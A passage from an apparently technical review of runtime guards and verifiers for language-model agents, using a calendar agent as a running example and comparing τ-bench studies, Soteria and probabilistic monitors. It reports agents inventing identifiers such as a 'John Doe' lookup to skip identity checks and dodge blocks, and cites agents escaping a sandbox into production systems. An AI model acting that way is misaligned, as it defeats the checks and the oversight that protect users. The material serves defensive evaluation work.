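Blocking unsafe actions raises the safe success rate only if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calendar agent gets 100 requests, completes 45 safely and 15 unsafely, and fails the other 40. A perfect guard stops the 15 unsafe completions. If the agent then completes three of those requests safely, safe success rises from 45% to 48%, while total completion falls from 60% to 48%. If the guard also stops some harmless calls, safe success may fall too.

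Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. Each model ran in three setups: alone; with a planning step and a verifier that had general instructions; and with the same planning step and verifier, but with the benchmark's rules added to the verifier's instructions. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. The table below gives average results across 2,970 runs. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

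| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The review by Dantas and colleagues says this study showed that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Both figures come from the study, but the rate of safe success (SSR) was already between 0% and 2.6% with no verifier, so pairing them wrongly suggests that blocking caused the low rate. Dantas and colleagues also list "enforcement reduces SSR" among the field's principal claims, but in this table the verifier with rules left SSR unchanged in one setting and slightly raised it in the other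 three.

In most of the violations, the agent invented an identifier. In one retail task run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode. The simulated database accepted this, and the agent completed the task without verifying the customer's identity. Nothing had blocked this agent, although Dantas and colleagues describe such inventions as a way round blocked actions.

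The 94% figure applies to one model in the retail domain, and it probably leaves out most of these inventions. Sah and colleagues' audit found invented data in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. If the rate was similar in the 690 runs with a verifier, about 650 of them contained a violation that the verifier missed. The verifier would have had to block about 10,000 proposals for those misses to be only 6% of all violations. The whole study recorded only 2,414 series of consecutive rejections, and nearly all of them consisted of a single rejected proposal. Sah and colleagues note that it is hard to determine where an identifier came from with a verifier that works only from text.

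The agents also recovered poorly. After an intervention, they completed the task in 21% to 26% of airline runs and 6% to 17% of retail runs. Raising the limit from 30 turns to 80 brought no further gain in retail. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), which is part of what Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. The researchers didn't test very large models and leave open whether those would have the same problem.

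Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, found a similar pattern in agents that operate a computer. They altered the environment of ordinary tasks so that an agent could easily cause harm while following a harmless instruction. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). The best guard reduced unsafe completions to 15 (33.3%), but safe completions stayed at 28.

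Sah and colleagues propose replacing the verifier's judgement of identifiers with code that checks whether each one appeared in an earlier tool result. The calendar agent's guard could accept an email address only if `list_events` had returned it for the event concerned. The language model could still request an email to an invented address, but the harness wouldn't send it.

### A checked plan as a way to recover

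*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve the recovery problem by giving the agent a checked plan before it calls any tool. A language model writes the plan as a set of states and steps, with conditions where it branches. The program verifier Dafny then checks that each call meets its tool's stated requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

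In one example, an agent has to cancel a flight reservation. It plans to look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and otherwise refuse. The plan omits a check the airline also requires, that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny finds the omission before the agent cancels anything, and the planner tries again, up to a set limit. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the one that passed the most.

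The agent may still depart from its plan, so a guard checks every call against the same rules. When the guard blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and the remaining steps. If the calendar agent tried to mention the clinic, for example, it would be shown that it still has to send the standard notice to Bob and Dana. During planning, Dafny also checks that every path to a successful end includes the required follow-up actions, and the guard checks for any that are missing when the task ends.

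He and colleagues compared Soteria with three other guards, using four language models and 207 tasks. The tasks came from newer versions of the airline and retail tests and a set of longer jobs with files and documents. These are the results for the strongest model and one of the smaller ones.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed safely, best other guard | Completed safely, Soteria |
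|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, files | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, files | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

Soteria had the highest rate of safe success for every model and benchmark, and no violations. However, He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the guard enforces, and they corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. The absence of violations therefore shows that the guard applied its rules, but not that the rules captured the whole policy. The gain in safe success is better evidence, because it also depends on whether the agent brought about the intended result, which the formulas don't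 determine.

Soteria doesn't always preserve usefulness. Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file tasks without a guard but only 18.6% with Soteria. The lost completions may all have been unsafe, but a user would notice the drop. Soteria also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from 32 to 80 cents, because it makes a new plan at each turn. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, it reduced the average cost from 97 to 43 cents.

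Whether the guard or the planning contributed more depended on the language model. In airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, an unchecked plan gave 32% safe success. Verifying the plan left this unchanged, and reusable sub-plans raised it to 38%. Adding the guard raised it to 62%, while total completion stayed at 62%, so every completed task now followed the rules. With GPT-5.4-mini, the planning contributed more. Checked plans and sub-plans raised safe success from 34% to 50%, and the guard added another 10 percentage points.

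Dantas and colleagues describe a similar result for Agent-C, which checks temporal rules while the language model is still writing a call and steers the model towards a permitted call. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

These results suggest that a guard should help the agent find a permitted action as well as refuse the forbidden one. They don't show how much of the improvement over Sah and colleagues' results comes from this help, because the language models were also stronger, the guards used code instead of a prompted language model, and the benchmarks and definitions of a violation differed. GPT-5.4-mini already completed 34% of airline tasks safely with no guard, while GPT-OSS-20B completed none of its airline tasks safely.

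Soteria guarantees that no executed call breaks a formula, provided every call passes through the guard. The checks on the plan also depend on each tool behaving as described. Writing and reviewing the formulas took a few hours per benchmark. The calendar agent needs far fewer formulas than the 24 for the airline, and its team could write the plan once instead of having a language model produce a new one for each request.

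### Estimating what the agent is likely to do

A guard with fixed rules gives no warning that a violation is becoming likely. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that watches an agent's calls and learns how often one state leads to another. It builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists the agent's states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. A model checker then calculates the probability of an outcome the team cares about, and the tool can raise an alert when that probability passes a threshold.

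For the calendar agent, the team could estimate how often a rejected notice leaves both Bob and the user uninformed. Suppose that after a rejection, the agent tries again 60% of the time, tells the user 30% of the time, and ends the task without a word 10% of the time. Half of its retries succeed, and the rest return it to the same state. The probability $x$ of a silent failure then satisfies

$$x = 0.1 + (0.6 \times 0.5)\,x,$$

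so $x = 0.1 / 0.7 \approx 0.14$. About one rejected notice in seven would leave nobody aware of the problem, although the agent gives up only 10% of the time after any single rejection.

Koohestani demonstrates the tool on an agent that repairs software, but reports no measured effect on safety. The tool's probabilities are correct only if the learned model is. Developers define the states by hand, and if the states don't record whether the mail service is working reliably, the tool will average its reliable and unreliable periods together. An event that hasn't yet been observed gets a probability of zero, so the tool can't warn about a first disclosure. When the team changes the language model, it should discard the old counts.

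Dantas and colleagues report measurements for ProbGuard, a related tool that learns its model from earlier runs. In driving tests, it gave up to about 16 seconds' warning without false alarms. In simulated household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agents completed 80% of their tasks. Because about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, the calendar agent needs a fixed rule for disclosure. Estimates can supplement that rule for outcomes that no single call causes.

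### How certain the evidence on guards is

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and included 38 studies. They followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting systematic reviews. One reviewer chose the studies, and the team later repeated the search as a check. Three members screened the 37 records from the repeat search and mostly agreed. But they found 11 relevant studies missing from the review, and unanimously judged three of the included studies out of scope.

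The review rates nine main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine that grades the certainty of evidence from High to Very Low. Two are Moderate and seven are Very Low, which means further research would probably produce substantially different figures. The Moderate claims, neither of which concerns guards, are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models usually write temporal logic with valid syntax.

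The ratings are lenient in one way, because Dantas and colleagues start each claim at High and lower it for problems such as relying on a single study, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. With the stricter start, even the two Moderate claims would drop a level. The claims about the verifier tax and about runtime rules achieving 100% compliance are both rated Very Low.

Tests by He and colleagues show why the claim of full compliance needs caution. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a guard built on rules with triggers, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions in code agents. When He and colleagues tested AgentSpec for comparison, between 46.5% and 93% of tasks had no violations, depending on the model and benchmark. A guard's score depends heavily on its rules and on how researchers count violations, so the calendar team should measure how often its agent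 completes the team's own tasks safely, with and without the guard.

### Watching the assumptions

Even a perfect guard enforces only the written rules, and the world may differ from the formal model. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that nobody can certify that written requirements match what people want, or that a model matches a changing world. They recommend making important assumptions explicit, monitoring them and tracking versions. In one of their examples, a program is rightly approved and runs correctly until a driver update reduces its available memory, at which point the approval is no longer justified.

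For the calendar agent, each assumption needs something to watch and a result that reopens the analysis.

| Assumption | What to watch | When to reopen the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Attendee lists and labels are correct | A monthly sample of events, checked by hand | An email went out on the basis of a wrong list |
| The user reads each confirmation | How quickly the user answers, and whether they reject an obviously bad test proposal | The user approves the test proposal |
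| Every message and change passes through the guard | The guard's log against the mail and calendar services' own logs | A service recorded something that the guard never saw |
| Each tool does what its description claims | Changes to the description, and results that contradict it | Either occurs |
| The code matches the formal model | Logged runs, replayed in the formal model | The formal model doesn't permit a run that happened |

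Comparing the logs is the most valuable check because it doesn't depend on the guard. If the calendar service starts notifying attendees automatically, its log will contain messages with no matching request from the agent, but the guard's log will look normal.

Soteria's guard includes a version of the tool check. After each call, it compares the result with the tool's description and aborts the run if they disagree, because the checks on the plan assumed that the tool would behave as described. In the calendar agent, if `update_event` reports success without changing the time, the guard should stop the run before the agent sends Bob the wrong notice.

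Some attendee lists may be wrong even if the sample contains no errors. If 3% of the lists were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$ chance of containing no errors. A month in which the sample shows no errors is therefore compatible with about 3% of the lists being wrong, which is 60 in a calendar of 2,000 events. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the team would have to check about 300 lists.

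Isolation during testing is also an assumption that can fail. Krentsel and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised production systems. The calendar team also relies on isolation when it runs a test copy of the agent with a fake mail service. Before each test, the team should confirm from inside the test environment that outside addresses are unreachable. It should also leave real credentials out of the test copy, so that the agent can't send Bob a real email if isolation fails.

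### Near misses

Each call the guard blocks is a near miss, and the guard's log already records them. Suppose the guard blocks two emails in 1,000 with one language model and 15 in 1,000 with its replacement. A proof that assumed the language model could request any call still holds, and no private details have leaked through the guarded route. But the new model is worse at recognising private details, so the team should recheck anything that still depends on its judgement, such as the free text it asks the user to approve. The team should also investigate if the number of blocked calls suddenly falls to zero, because the guard may have stopped receiving calls.

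Incidents that no rule forbids are more informative than blocked actions. If the ten-minute limit held but Bob complains that a notice arrived after he had left for the meeting, the rule was too weak. Someone with authority over the requirement has to set a new limit, because the guard can't detect the gap Krentsel and colleagues describe between written requirements and people's wishes. The complaint should then go into the scenario list.

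The team also needs to decide in advance what the agent may do during an investigation. A sensible fallback for the calendar agent is to let it read events and suggest times, while the user makes the changes and writes the emails. Without an agreed fallback, the agent will probably keep all its permissions until the investigation is over.
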